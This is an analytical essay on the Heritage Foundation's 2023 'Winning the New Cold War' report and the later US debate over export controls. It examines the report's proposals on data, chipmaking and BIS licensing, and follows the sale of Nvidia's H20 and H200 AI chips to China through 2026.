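# The Heritage Foundation on US–China Technology Competition and Export Controls

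## The 2023 report and its view of China's technology ambitions

The Heritage Foundation is a think tank in Washington, founded by conservative activists in 1973. Its staff have written policy programmes for Republican administrations since Ronald Reagan's. On 28 March 2023 it published *Winning the New Cold War*, a plan for American policy towards China, less than six months after the United States imposed its first sweeping controls on chip sales to the country. The plan covers subjects from fentanyl to nuclear warheads, but much of it concerns technology: which American goods, data and money should reach China, and how the United States can make more of its own computer chips. Heritage's analysts returned to the plan in 2025, during the dispute over Nvidia's AI chips.

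Four people edited the report. James Carafano ran Heritage's institute for foreign and defence policy. Michael Pillsbury, Heritage's senior fellow for China strategy, had worked on policy planning in Reagan's Pentagon. In his 2015 bestseller, *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, he argues that China has a secret strategy to replace the United States as the leading power. Jeff Smith directed the Asian Studies Center, where Andrew Harding was a research assistant. More than two dozen specialists contributed, including a few from outside Heritage, such as Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute.

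The proposals fill 48 short chapters, all in the same format. "Issue" describes the Chinese conduct or the American failing, "Action" states what the United States should do, "Implementation" names the law or agency involved, "Impact" gives the expected effect, and "Allies" covers the role of other governments. The format makes proposals easy to find but leaves little room for argument about their merits. Costs come up under "Impact", often in a sentence or two, and no section is set aside for evidence that a measure would work.

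It is fair to treat the report as the Heritage Foundation's position, although the printed edition opens with a notice, routine in Heritage research papers, that nothing in the text necessarily reflects the foundation's views. The press release, *Heritage Releases Plan to Win the ‘New Cold War’ With China* (2023), presents the plan as the foundation's most comprehensive set of recommendations on the subject. Smith (2025), in *Don’t Feed the Beast*, an opinion article for The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage founded, calls the report "our landmark paper" and cites it as proof that Heritage supports chip controls. Smith says Heritage calls on the US government to "limit Chinese access to advanced technology with dual-use applications", but in the report those words are addressed to American partners and allies, who "must also" do so. The demand on Washington appears elsewhere in the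 same chapter, so the citation is loose but not misleading.

### The Cold War comparison

The Heritage Foundation's *Introduction* (2023) deliberately uses the Cold War label. It draws on Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster to define a cold war as an open but limited rivalry, marked by mistrust and hostility, that stops short of violence. It adds that the rivals must be superpowers and the rivalry worldwide. It argues that China has been waging a cold war for years, whatever American officials call it. Carafano called this "indisputable" in The Washington Times (2023).

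To support its claim that China is following a single strategy, the 2023 report quotes Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Pillsbury, one of the report's editors, among others. Those quotations add little. The conduct the report lists is better evidence: industrial espionage, military pressure on Taiwan, and trade punishment of South Korea and Australia. But one can accept every item and still doubt that they are all part of one strategy.

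The Heritage Foundation expects the new Cold War to differ from the last one. It thinks proxy wars are less likely, because Beijing prefers to buy influence, but it considers China a more capable opponent than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was a military power but never the economic equal of the United States, while China's economy can match or overtake America's. China also trades with countries around the world. In *This Is How We Win a New Cold War With China*, Heritage president Kevin Roberts (2023) names two advantages that Washington had against Moscow and lacks now: a firm coalition of allies and an economic break with the adversary that was already nearly complete. By contrast, US goods trade with China was about $650 billion in 2021. Heritage concludes that the United States cannot rely on the free world to cut China off or on an arms race to cripple it.

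The Heritage Foundation favors a partial separation from China, which it calls "targeted decoupling." It wants companies in the most sensitive industries to leave China whatever the cost, and describes this as a defensive measure, not an economic strategy. Much depends on which industries count as sensitive, and Heritage largely leaves that to Congress.

China also depends on the United States for technology. Many Chinese products need high-end American chips or software, and Heritage reports that American software makes up more than 94 percent of the operating systems on China's computers and smartphones. That figure overstates China's dependence because it includes Android, whose core code anyone may copy and modify. Chips are stronger evidence of dependence than operating systems.

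### What China wants, and where AI comes in

The Heritage Foundation attributes two technological aims to the Chinese Communist Party. The party seeks dominance over information and technology, which Heritage thinks may become the defining commodities of the century, so it invests heavily in artificial intelligence and quantum computing. It also wants self-sufficiency, especially in "chokepoint technologies", so that Washington has less leverage in a crisis. Heritage does not define the phrase, which usually means products that only a few firms can make and that buyers cannot easily replace, such as the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. Heritage adds that China still needs foreign capital, markets and expertise.

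Made in China 2025, an industrial plan Beijing published in 2015, sets targets for domestic production, which is solid evidence that China wants to be self-sufficient. Whether it also wants dominance is harder to establish, because a government may spend heavily on AI to catch up, to grow richer or to gain power over others, and the spending looks much the same in each case.

AI gets very little space in the report. None of the 48 chapters is about it, although drones, shipping and illegal fishing each have one. The main text mentions AI in four sentences. One is the sentence on Chinese investment. Two are in the chapter on intellectual property, where Heritage warns that China seeks an overwhelming advantage in AI and quantum computing for information warfare. Heritage calls for faster work on countermeasures there but doesn't describe any. The last, in the chapter on data, describes AI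 as a tool of the police state. The chapter on semiconductors mentions smartphones and fighter jets but not AI.

The timing partly explains why the 2023 report gives AI so little attention, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only four months before. But in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, had already warned at length that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI. Heritage's emphasis changed soon after the 2023 report. By June 2025 Smith and Burack (2025), in *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*, expected the AI race to play a "decisive role" in the new Cold War. When Heritage's analysts cite the 2023 report against the sale of AI chips, they are applying a general rule about sensitive technology to a case that the report hardly considers.

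### Cutting the flow of data

The chapter on data opens with Xi Jinping, who in 2013 compared data to oil and told the Chinese Academy of Sciences, "Whoever controls big data technologies will control the resources for development". The Heritage Foundation argues that data supports critical technologies, commerce and weapons, and that China collects it abroad, by theft and by ordinary purchase, while keeping foreigners away from its own. It says Chinese law and party pressure mean no company in China can refuse the state, so the party can obtain any sensitive data such a company receives.

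Heritage wants the United States to reduce sharply the data that flows from America and its allies to organisations that are in China or answer to the party. It asks for action by several bodies:

- The Commerce Department should finish and enforce its rules on foreign information and communications technology, under an executive order of May 2019, and use them to block or unwind deals that send large amounts of American data to China.
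- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government panel that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, should prohibit large transfers of data to Chinese organisations.
- The government should stop American companies from helping China to keep its data inside its own borders.
- Congress should pass a privacy law, change sanctions law so that the president can block data flows, and extend export controls to commercial transfers of data that threaten national security.

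Other chapters add an immediate ban on TikTok and a definition of "sensitive data" that covers location records and anything that identifies a person.

Heritage's two justifications for the measures do not fit together well. It says that "commercial reciprocity" should guide them, which suggests that the United States could relax them if China opened up its own data. The security argument gives no reason to do so, because if the party can take whatever a Chinese company holds, access to Chinese data does not make the American data held by that company any safer.

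Heritage also argues that Americans should not contribute to a surveillance state, since the AI systems behind the repression in the Xinjiang region, where China has detained Uyghurs in great numbers, depend on vast data sets. The moral point is clear enough, but the causal claim is weak because Heritage offers no evidence that American records feed those systems, and police in Xinjiang would draw mostly on data they collect there. The espionage argument is much stronger, because the location and health records of American officials would obviously be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

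A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans or restricts transactions that would give China access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, including health, financial and location records. The rule is narrower than Heritage's proposal, which would cover large data flows in general.

### Making more chips at home

According to the Heritage Foundation, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Samsung of South Korea makes the other 8 percent. In its account, a war over Taiwan would therefore cut off the supply on which American industry and the American armed forces rely. China is spending heavily on its own production and aims to be 70 percent self-sufficient by 2025, though Heritage notes that Chinese firms have struggled to reach that goal. The endnotes of the printed edition cite an October 2021 CNBC article for TSMC's share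 but give no source for the Chinese goal.

Congress had already acted on the problem with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which set aside about $39 billion in grants for chip factories and created a 25 percent tax credit for building and equipping them. Heritage objects that the Act does not deal with supply chains comprehensively and contains security loopholes. The chapter does not identify the loopholes. Its endnotes cite two commentaries from the summer of 2022 by Dustin Carmack, a Heritage research fellow who contributed to the report. The Act did include one safeguard of the kind Heritage wanted. It barred companies that took the money from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

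Heritage would rather work through taxes and regulation. It mainly wants "full and immediate expensing", which lets a company deduct the whole cost of research, machinery or a building from its taxable income in the year it spends the money. Otherwise the company must spread the deduction over years, or decades for a factory building, and a later deduction is worth less than one today. Chip plants cost billions before they earn anything, so the delay hurts them more than most businesses. In 2022, shortly before the report came out, US law began requiring firms to spread domestic research costs over five years instead of deducting them at once. Heritage also wants less regulation, lower federal spending, more counterintelligence work against the theft of chip technology, and priority for chip projects at the Development Finance Corporation, the US agency that finances investment abroad. Some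 of the new capacity would go to partners such as Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

The mechanism is sound as far as it goes, but the chapter does not estimate how much more a factory costs in Arizona than in Taiwan, or how much of that gap tax reform would close. Heritage presents TSMC's $40 billion plan for Arizona as the sort of project that tax reform would help, but this example does not settle the question because the plan came four months after the CHIPS Act became law. TSMC had announced its first plant there in 2020, before the subsidies existed, but it later accepted up to $6.6 billion in grants.

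Congress eventually used both methods. Its July 2025 tax law restored immediate deductions for equipment and domestic research, extended them to many new factory buildings, and raised the CHIPS Act's tax credit to 35 percent.

Heritage also slightly misdescribes the danger. It says that more production at home would stop China from using chips as a weapon, as it did with rare earths against Japan in 2010. China could do that because it dominated the supply of rare earths, but it does not dominate advanced chips. The 92 percent figure shows exposure to a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. That exposure is a reason to build factories elsewhere, but it is a different threat from a Chinese embargo.

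### The rules in force in March 2023

Heritage's remaining technology proposals build on existing American export controls. These legal rules require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how to a foreign country or buyer, or forbid it entirely. Many of them cover dual-use technology, such as advanced chips, which has both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the dual-use rules and decides on licences. The department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. A foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines may need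 an American licence to supply a Chinese customer.

An outbound investment restriction requires Americans to report certain investments in a foreign country, or forbids them. Kilcrease (2024), in testimony to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, explained that such rules target particular deals that may transfer industrial know-how to China, not capital in general. Direct investment means buying or building a business and having a say in how it is run, while portfolio investment means buying shares or bonds without getting a say in management.

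At the time of the report, US policy on chips consisted of the controls that BIS issued on 7 October 2022. These required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, which are processors built to train and run AI models. The rule covered chips that exceeded set limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. BIS also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants produce such chips, and used foreign direct product rules to cover chips made outside the United States. BIS wanted to limit China's compute, the processing capacity available for training and running AI models, because of its military uses. It didn't think refusing military buyers alone was enough, because China's policy of military-civil fusion puts civilian companies and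 research at the service of the armed forces. Numerical limits give companies an incentive to design chips that fall just below them, and Nvidia soon did. It took the same approach with its later H20, as CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* describes.

BIS wrote these controls, but the Heritage Foundation credits them to Congress in the one sentence where it approves of them. A few lines earlier, Heritage accuses BIS of putting export revenue before national security.

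## Export controls: the case for denying China advanced technology

The Heritage Foundation makes its case for tighter export controls in a chapter of about two pages, "Expand Export Controls". The argument has five steps:

1. American technology strengthens China's army and helps the party to repress its own people.
2. The party effectively controls every company in China, so technology sold to a civilian buyer can end up with the army.
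3. BIS, which should stop such sales, tends to put export revenue first and has not carried out an instruction that Congress gave in 2018.
4. Only a few countries make the most advanced products, so narrow controls can work if those countries join in.
5. American firms will lose money, but the loss is worth bearing.

### Where American technology ends up

Heritage gives two examples of harmful exports, surveillance data and parts for hypersonic missiles, and cites an October 2022 Washington Post investigation for the second. The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee gives a longer list in its December 2023 review of BIS. The list includes American chip technology that helped China develop hypersonic weapons, Intel and Nvidia chips that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory obtained, and DNA equipment from the American company Thermo Fisher that twice turned up in Xinjiang.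 These cases show that American goods reach the Chinese army and police. It is harder to tell how much difference the goods made, or whether China could have bought equivalents elsewhere.

Heritage's claim about Chinese companies is also fairly strong, because it only has to show that no firm can refuse the party, not that the party runs every firm. The House committee argues that Chinese law may oblige a buyer to hand over technology that American law forbids it to pass on, and that American officials are unlikely to detect this inside China. The committee wants officials to presume that every Chinese buyer will divert its purchases to military or surveillance uses.

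This reasoning sets no obvious limit on what to ban. If any Chinese company may supply the army, and a richer China can afford a stronger one, almost every export looks dangerous. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Republican congressman, drew that conclusion: "We've got to stop everything going to China." Heritage wants narrow controls, but these make sense only if officials choose particular products and deny them to all Chinese buyers. The October 2022 chip controls work roughly that way, but Heritage refers only to "important dual-use technologies" and does not explain how to choose them.

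### BIS and the 2018 mandate

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. Congress did not define "foundational", which people generally take to mean established technology on which much else depends, such as chipmaking machines. The Act requires a licence, at a minimum, for exports of these technologies to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. It also required officials to consider whether foreign suppliers had the same technology and whether controls would hold back American research. Heritage's summary, that Congress voted to restrict these exports to China, leaves out the discretion this gave officials.

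Still, the complaint is mostly right. More than five years after the Act, the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted no controls on foundational technologies. It also found that the Act's required review of licence rules in light of military-civil fusion had produced no new controls. But Heritage's evidence comes from a May 2022 BIS notice, mainly about marine toxins, in which BIS proposed to stop labelling technologies as "emerging" or "foundational". Without those labels, the count of "foundational" controls would stay at zero even if BIS added new controls.

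The October 2022 controls covered chips and chipmaking machines, which are foundational in any ordinary sense. Heritage credits these controls to Congress and wonders whether BIS will implement them, although its own endnote cites the BIS press release. The mistake matters because the controls are the best evidence against Heritage's view of the agency.

The House committee answers that evidence by describing BIS as an agency that acts only after a crisis. It says BIS controlled advanced chips only after American technology had turned up in the hypersonic programme. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, offers a kinder explanation in testimony published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Traditional controls mostly covered items with a fairly direct link to weapons, and governments agreed on them jointly without singling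 out a country. Since 2022 the rules have targeted strategic threats from China and Russia, and they sometimes cover basic commercial goods. On this account, some of the apparent laxity before 2022 was the result of the older policy.

### What the licence figures show

According to Heritage, the scarce data available shows that BIS approves "almost all transactions with malign PRC entities". It cites an October 2021 Reuters article on licences to supply Huawei, the telecoms company, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, both of which are on the Entity List. Reuters reported that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. "Almost all" is accurate for SMIC, since BIS approved more than nine in ten applications to supply it, but overstates the approval rate for Huawei, which was 69 percent.

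An approved licence lets a seller ship goods up to a stated value, usually over four years, but does not show that the seller shipped anything. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which also cites the approvals, puts licensed exports of controlled goods from the United States to China at just $1.5 billion in 2021. The two figures do not cover quite the same goods, since suppliers to Huawei and SMIC also needed licences for ordinary goods and for some goods made abroad. Even so, the $100 billion is clearly no guide to actual trade.

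The approvals also do not show that BIS broke its own rules. For Huawei, the presumption of denial covered only items that could support 5G networks. For SMIC, it originally covered only items uniquely needed to make chips at or below 10 nanometres, the most advanced kind. The policy was to let both companies buy older technology. The House committee objects to that policy and wants the presumption to cover everything sold to a listed company. It also wants "presumption of denial" to mean refusal in practically every case, because neither the law nor the regulations define the phrase.

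Licence figures also leave out most of the trade. By the committee's count, nearly 98 percent of 2020 exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive goods, went without a licence. Most of Heritage's proposals for BIS concern how it handles licences, so they would not affect those exports unless BIS also required licences for more of them.

### Changing how BIS decides

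When a company applies to BIS for a licence, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review the application. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair, a BIS official, decides nearly all cases alone. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the president.

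Heritage would let at least one national security agency, such as the Pentagon, veto licences for dangerous Chinese organisations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee prefers a milder change, a majority vote on the Operating Committee. Neither proposal has become law. By the House committee's own figures, majority voting would have little immediate effect. BIS processed more than 41,000 applications in fiscal year 2021, and fewer than 1 percent reached the Operating Committee. In fiscal year 2019, the Operating Committee's chair went against the majority of departments 23 times. The House committee replies that short deadlines and heavy paperwork discourage objections. This is plausible, but it means nobody knows how many disputes there would otherwise be.

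The effect of a veto would also depend heavily on which department held it. In one case the House committee describes, the State Department had concerns about a sale to a company on the Entity List for its part in the repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense both argued for the sale because the item was unrelated to the reason for the listing, and the licence was granted. Giving Defense a veto would not have changed the outcome, since it supported the sale.

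Heritage's most drastic option is to move export controls out of the Commerce Department altogether. It wants Congress to consider this after a review, and mentions a 2022 bill, H.R. 9241, that would have given the authority to the Defense Department. Supporters of a move argue that a department created to promote trade will never restrict it willingly, and several former officials told the House committee much the same about BIS. But the Pentagon has its own bias, toward restriction. In the 1980s it insisted on keeping controls on personal computers that, The Economist remarked, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places". The bill lapsed in January 2023, and BIS still writes the rules. In November 2026 it issued new controls on remote access to advanced computing, which the law firm Wiley covers in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

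Heritage's proposals on transparency have had more success. Heritage wants BIS to give Congress written justifications and public testimony for licences "subject to the 2018 mandate", so that members can examine the reasoning rather than infer it from totals. Read literally, though, the proposal would cover few licences, because BIS had designated no foundational technologies. Heritage's request for regular data on licences for companies on the Entity List is more useful, and Congress largely granted it in the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 August 2025.

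BIS must now report every year to one committee in each chamber of Congress on licence applications and enforcement. The reports cover organisations in countries under an American arms embargo if those organisations are on the Entity List or a separate list of military buyers, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025). Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* explains that Congress could previously get the same information on request.

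In *Chinese Exports Controls Overdue*, a 19FortyFive article welcoming the October 2022 controls, Heritage analysts Min-Hua Chiang and Erin Walsh called for more staff and resources for BIS, as well as oversight. The 2023 chapter includes the oversight but not the staff or resources, even though written justifications would add to BIS's work.

### Bringing the allies along

Controls achieve little if China can buy the same product from another country. Few companies outside the United States sell the best chipmaking machines, chiefly ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, which is why the Heritage Foundation thinks narrow restrictions can work. It calls alignment with the Dutch and Japanese governments a top priority. The United States had already reached a deal with both governments in January 2023, two months before the report, and both introduced new licence requirements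 later that year. The three countries could not rely on the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for dual-use controls, because Russia is a member and any member can block a change.

If persuasion fails, Heritage would use "secondary sanctions" against companies in friendly countries. It uses the term for both a foreign direct product rule, which would require an American licence for a Dutch machine, for instance, and a ban on transactions, which goes further by cutting the company off from American business. The threat is serious because, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines all depend to some extent on American technology. Washington has so far been reluctant to use this power against close allies. When BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

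Congress may soon end that restraint. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, introduced in the House in April, is very close to what Heritage proposed. It would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the United States would have to impose the controls on their companies. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed, which is a limited version of the veto Heritage wants for security agencies.

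As of early December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). An earlier version banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators had softened that part to require American permission instead.

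The Dutch government regards the bill as an attack on its sovereignty. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with the Dutch, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua, China's state news agency, has every reason to publicise the dispute, but it was relaying a report by Politico. Coercing allies may close a gap in the controls while making it harder to build the firm coalition that Roberts says America lacks, a risk Heritage does not discuss.

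Heritage wants fewer controls on exports to America's closest partners. It singles out AUKUS, the pact under which Australia, Britain and the United States are developing submarines and other military technology, because licensing rules were slowing the work. Washington has largely done this. In 2024 BIS dropped many licence requirements for Australia and Britain, and the State Department, which controls arms exports, exempted much of the defence trade among the three countries.

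### The Soviet precedent

Heritage predicts that without ready access to American technology, China could fall behind as the Soviet Union did. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a historical study in the Texas National Security Review, gives good reasons to doubt the comparison. It examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States, Japan and most of NATO restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

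CoCom's controls began with military products and expanded to the know-how behind them, then to common computers. Western technology still reached the Soviet Union. In 1982 a senior CIA official estimated that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Member governments granted thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, and some companies cheated. Toshiba of Japan sold the Soviets milling machines that made their submarines quieter, after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Pentagon calculated that America's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

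The current controls have expanded in the same way. In October 2023 BIS extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI systems need. Some of this was enforcement, since Chinese buyers had been evading the existing controls through third countries. But each addition gives allies more to object to.

The study's most damaging point for Heritage is that the Soviet Union lagged despite acquiring a great deal of Western technology. It could not use that technology well because its factories had little reason to innovate and poor links with suppliers. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing and improving on the technology they obtain. Huawei, for example, recovered from American sanctions that commentators had called lethal.

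Even so, the study accepts that CoCom probably slowed the Soviets down. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped to give the United States a lead of two to five years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee talks of "denying and delaying" China's access, and CoCom's history supports the case for delay. It offers little support for Heritage's larger hope of dramatically reversing China's gains over the past decade. Heritage expects controls to achieve that only in combination with defence investment, economic growth and help from allies.

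### What the controls cost

Heritage admits that some firms will lose deals and revenue and that share prices may fall. "It is worth the cost," it writes, but it gives no estimate. The House committee suggests the cost is trivial because the $1.5 billion of licensed exports in 2021 was only about 1 percent of American sales to China. But that figure predates the October 2022 controls, which brought far more valuable trade under licence. The costs are now much larger and also fall on allies. The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

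Chip companies argue that lost sales also mean less research. American chipmakers spend nearly a fifth of their revenue on research and development, so if they kept to that ratio, losing $5 billion in sales would cut research spending by about $1 billion. The Chinese firms that replaced them would have more to spend on research. This is a better objection than the complaint about profits, because it concerns the technological lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

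The House committee, which supports controls, replies that innovation alone cannot preserve the lead against a country that massively subsidises its industries and takes technology from others. The office of Senator Kim, a Democratic sponsor of the MATCH Act, adds that the bill would hold American and allied companies to the same rules. That would stop ASML or Tokyo Electron from picking up the orders that American toolmakers have to refuse, but it would not replace the lost research money. Heritage's proposed tax deductions for chipmakers might replace some of it, though Heritage never compares the two sums.

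## Selling AI chips to China: the H20, B30A and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its chip limits in October 2023. The H20 has far less processing power than Nvidia's best chips but plenty of fast memory. Processing power matters most for training AI models, while memory matters more for running them. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H20s in 2024, which earned Nvidia $12–15 billion, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Demand jumped in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models that were nearly as good as the leading American ones and far cheaper to develop. Heritage's analysts disagreed with a Republican president over whether to keep selling such chips.

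### How the rules changed

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned H20 sales to China, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person, and Trump lifted the ban in July. When the Commerce Department was slow to issue licences, Trump agreed in August to speed them up in return for 15 percent of the revenue. He called the H20 "obsolete". The Chinese government then told its companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia sold hardly any.

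Nvidia was already working on the B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell chip for China. Trump declined to allow it, but on 8 December 2025 he approved the H200 in return for a 25 percent share. The H200 is from the older Hopper generation but has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. On the day of the approval, Smith published an appeal urging Trump to refuse, quoting the administration's own AI Action Plan on the need to deny adversaries advanced compute.

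On 13 January 2026, BIS turned the decision into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions. For each product, the processing power sent to China must stay below half of what American customers have received. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that barred users, such as the Chinese military, will not get access to the chips, even remotely. A US laboratory must also test the chips.

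The testing requirement is probably also meant to let the government collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan and sent to America for testing count as imports, so the government can tax them before they go on to China. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, explains this arrangement and finds the safeguards almost unenforceable, because they rely on Chinese cloud companies to screen and report their customers even when the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want them to.

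### What China bought

Chinese customs officials told their agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies to buy them only if necessary. By mid-May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but none had received a chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). There is some support for Heritage's old complaint that BIS puts sales first. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter say Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

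In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper products to China reached $2.4 billion in its third quarter. But on 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and had left them out of its sales forecast (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

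The halt came a week after Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It also came a day after BIS issued its rule on remote access. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements. *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings* (Hu and Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huang was soon back in charge.

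### Congress and Heritage Action

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the government to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Congress could block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so blocking a sale would normally take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has a similar power over arms sales but has never stopped one that way. The bill's ban on the most advanced chips would probably matter more, because it would write the existing restrictions into law. The Chip Security Act would require technology that verifies where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the technology industry opposed both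 bills and the MATCH Act. Senator Scott agreed in December to attach all three to the defence bill.

Heritage has supported the bills through its lobbying affiliate, Heritage Action, which signed a letter to House leaders on 27 August 2026, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Heritage Action's House lobbyist had made the same case in The Daily Signal in May, in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (West, 2026). The article describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as codifying Trump's prohibition on selling Blackwell, H200 and Rubin chips, but Trump had approved H200 sales five months earlier. The foundation's own analysts appear to have published nothing on the subject since Smith's article of 8 December 2025, and by July 2026 Heritage's website listed Burack as a former adviser.

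### The gap between American and Chinese chips

Smith and Burack make Heritage's fullest case against selling AI chips to China in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (October 2025). They believe America is firmly ahead in a race to build AI that will power economies and, increasingly, armies, and that China most needs compute to catch up. They reply to three arguments for selling chips, which they associate mainly with Huang.

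Supporters of sales argue that the H20 and B30A are safe to sell because Nvidia makes better chips for American customers. Smith and Burack reply that the chips are still better for many tasks than anything China can mass-produce. That is the right comparison, because a Chinese laboratory benefits from any chip that beats the one it would otherwise use. The argument is strong against selling the B30A and H200. According to McGuire, Huawei does not plan to release a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. The argument is weaker against selling the H20. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has about the same processing power as the H200. This would make the 910C several times faster than the H20 at raw calculation. The H20's advantages were instead its memory, its software and Nvidia's ability to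 supply it in bulk.

Smith and Burack next use production figures to answer the argument that controls have already failed because Chinese chips have caught up. A Commerce Department official said that Huawei could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while other estimates were closer to 1 million. They put Nvidia's output at roughly 10 million, which makes Huawei's 2 to 10 percent of Nvidia's.

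The 10 million figure is probably too high. McGuire cites Huang's own figure of four to five million, which would raise Huawei's share to between 4 and 25 percent. The larger number may count the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately. But counting chips also overstates Huawei's position, because its chips are much weaker. Computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, is a better measure.

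| Estimate | Huawei | Nvidia or US | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025, low figure (Smith and Burack) | 200,000 | 10 million | 2% |
| Chips in 2025, high figure (Smith and Burack) | 1 million | 10 million | 10% |
| Computing power in 2025, middle case (McGuire) | 400,000 chips | 4.5 million chips | under 3% |
| Computing power in 2025, high case (McGuire) | 800,000 chips | 4.5 million chips | about 5% |

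McGuire expects Huawei's share to fall to 1 or 2 percent by 2027. Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee a newer estimate that already puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of America's. Chinese chips have not caught up, and Smith and Burack's argument would be stronger if it used computing power instead of a count.

The January rule could have greatly increased China's supply of AI chips. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers. The rule allowed sales to China of up to half the American total, or 850,000, and a comparable AMD chip raises the limit to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. That is more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected China's own factories to produce in 2026. Actual sales were far below the limit. At around $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips.

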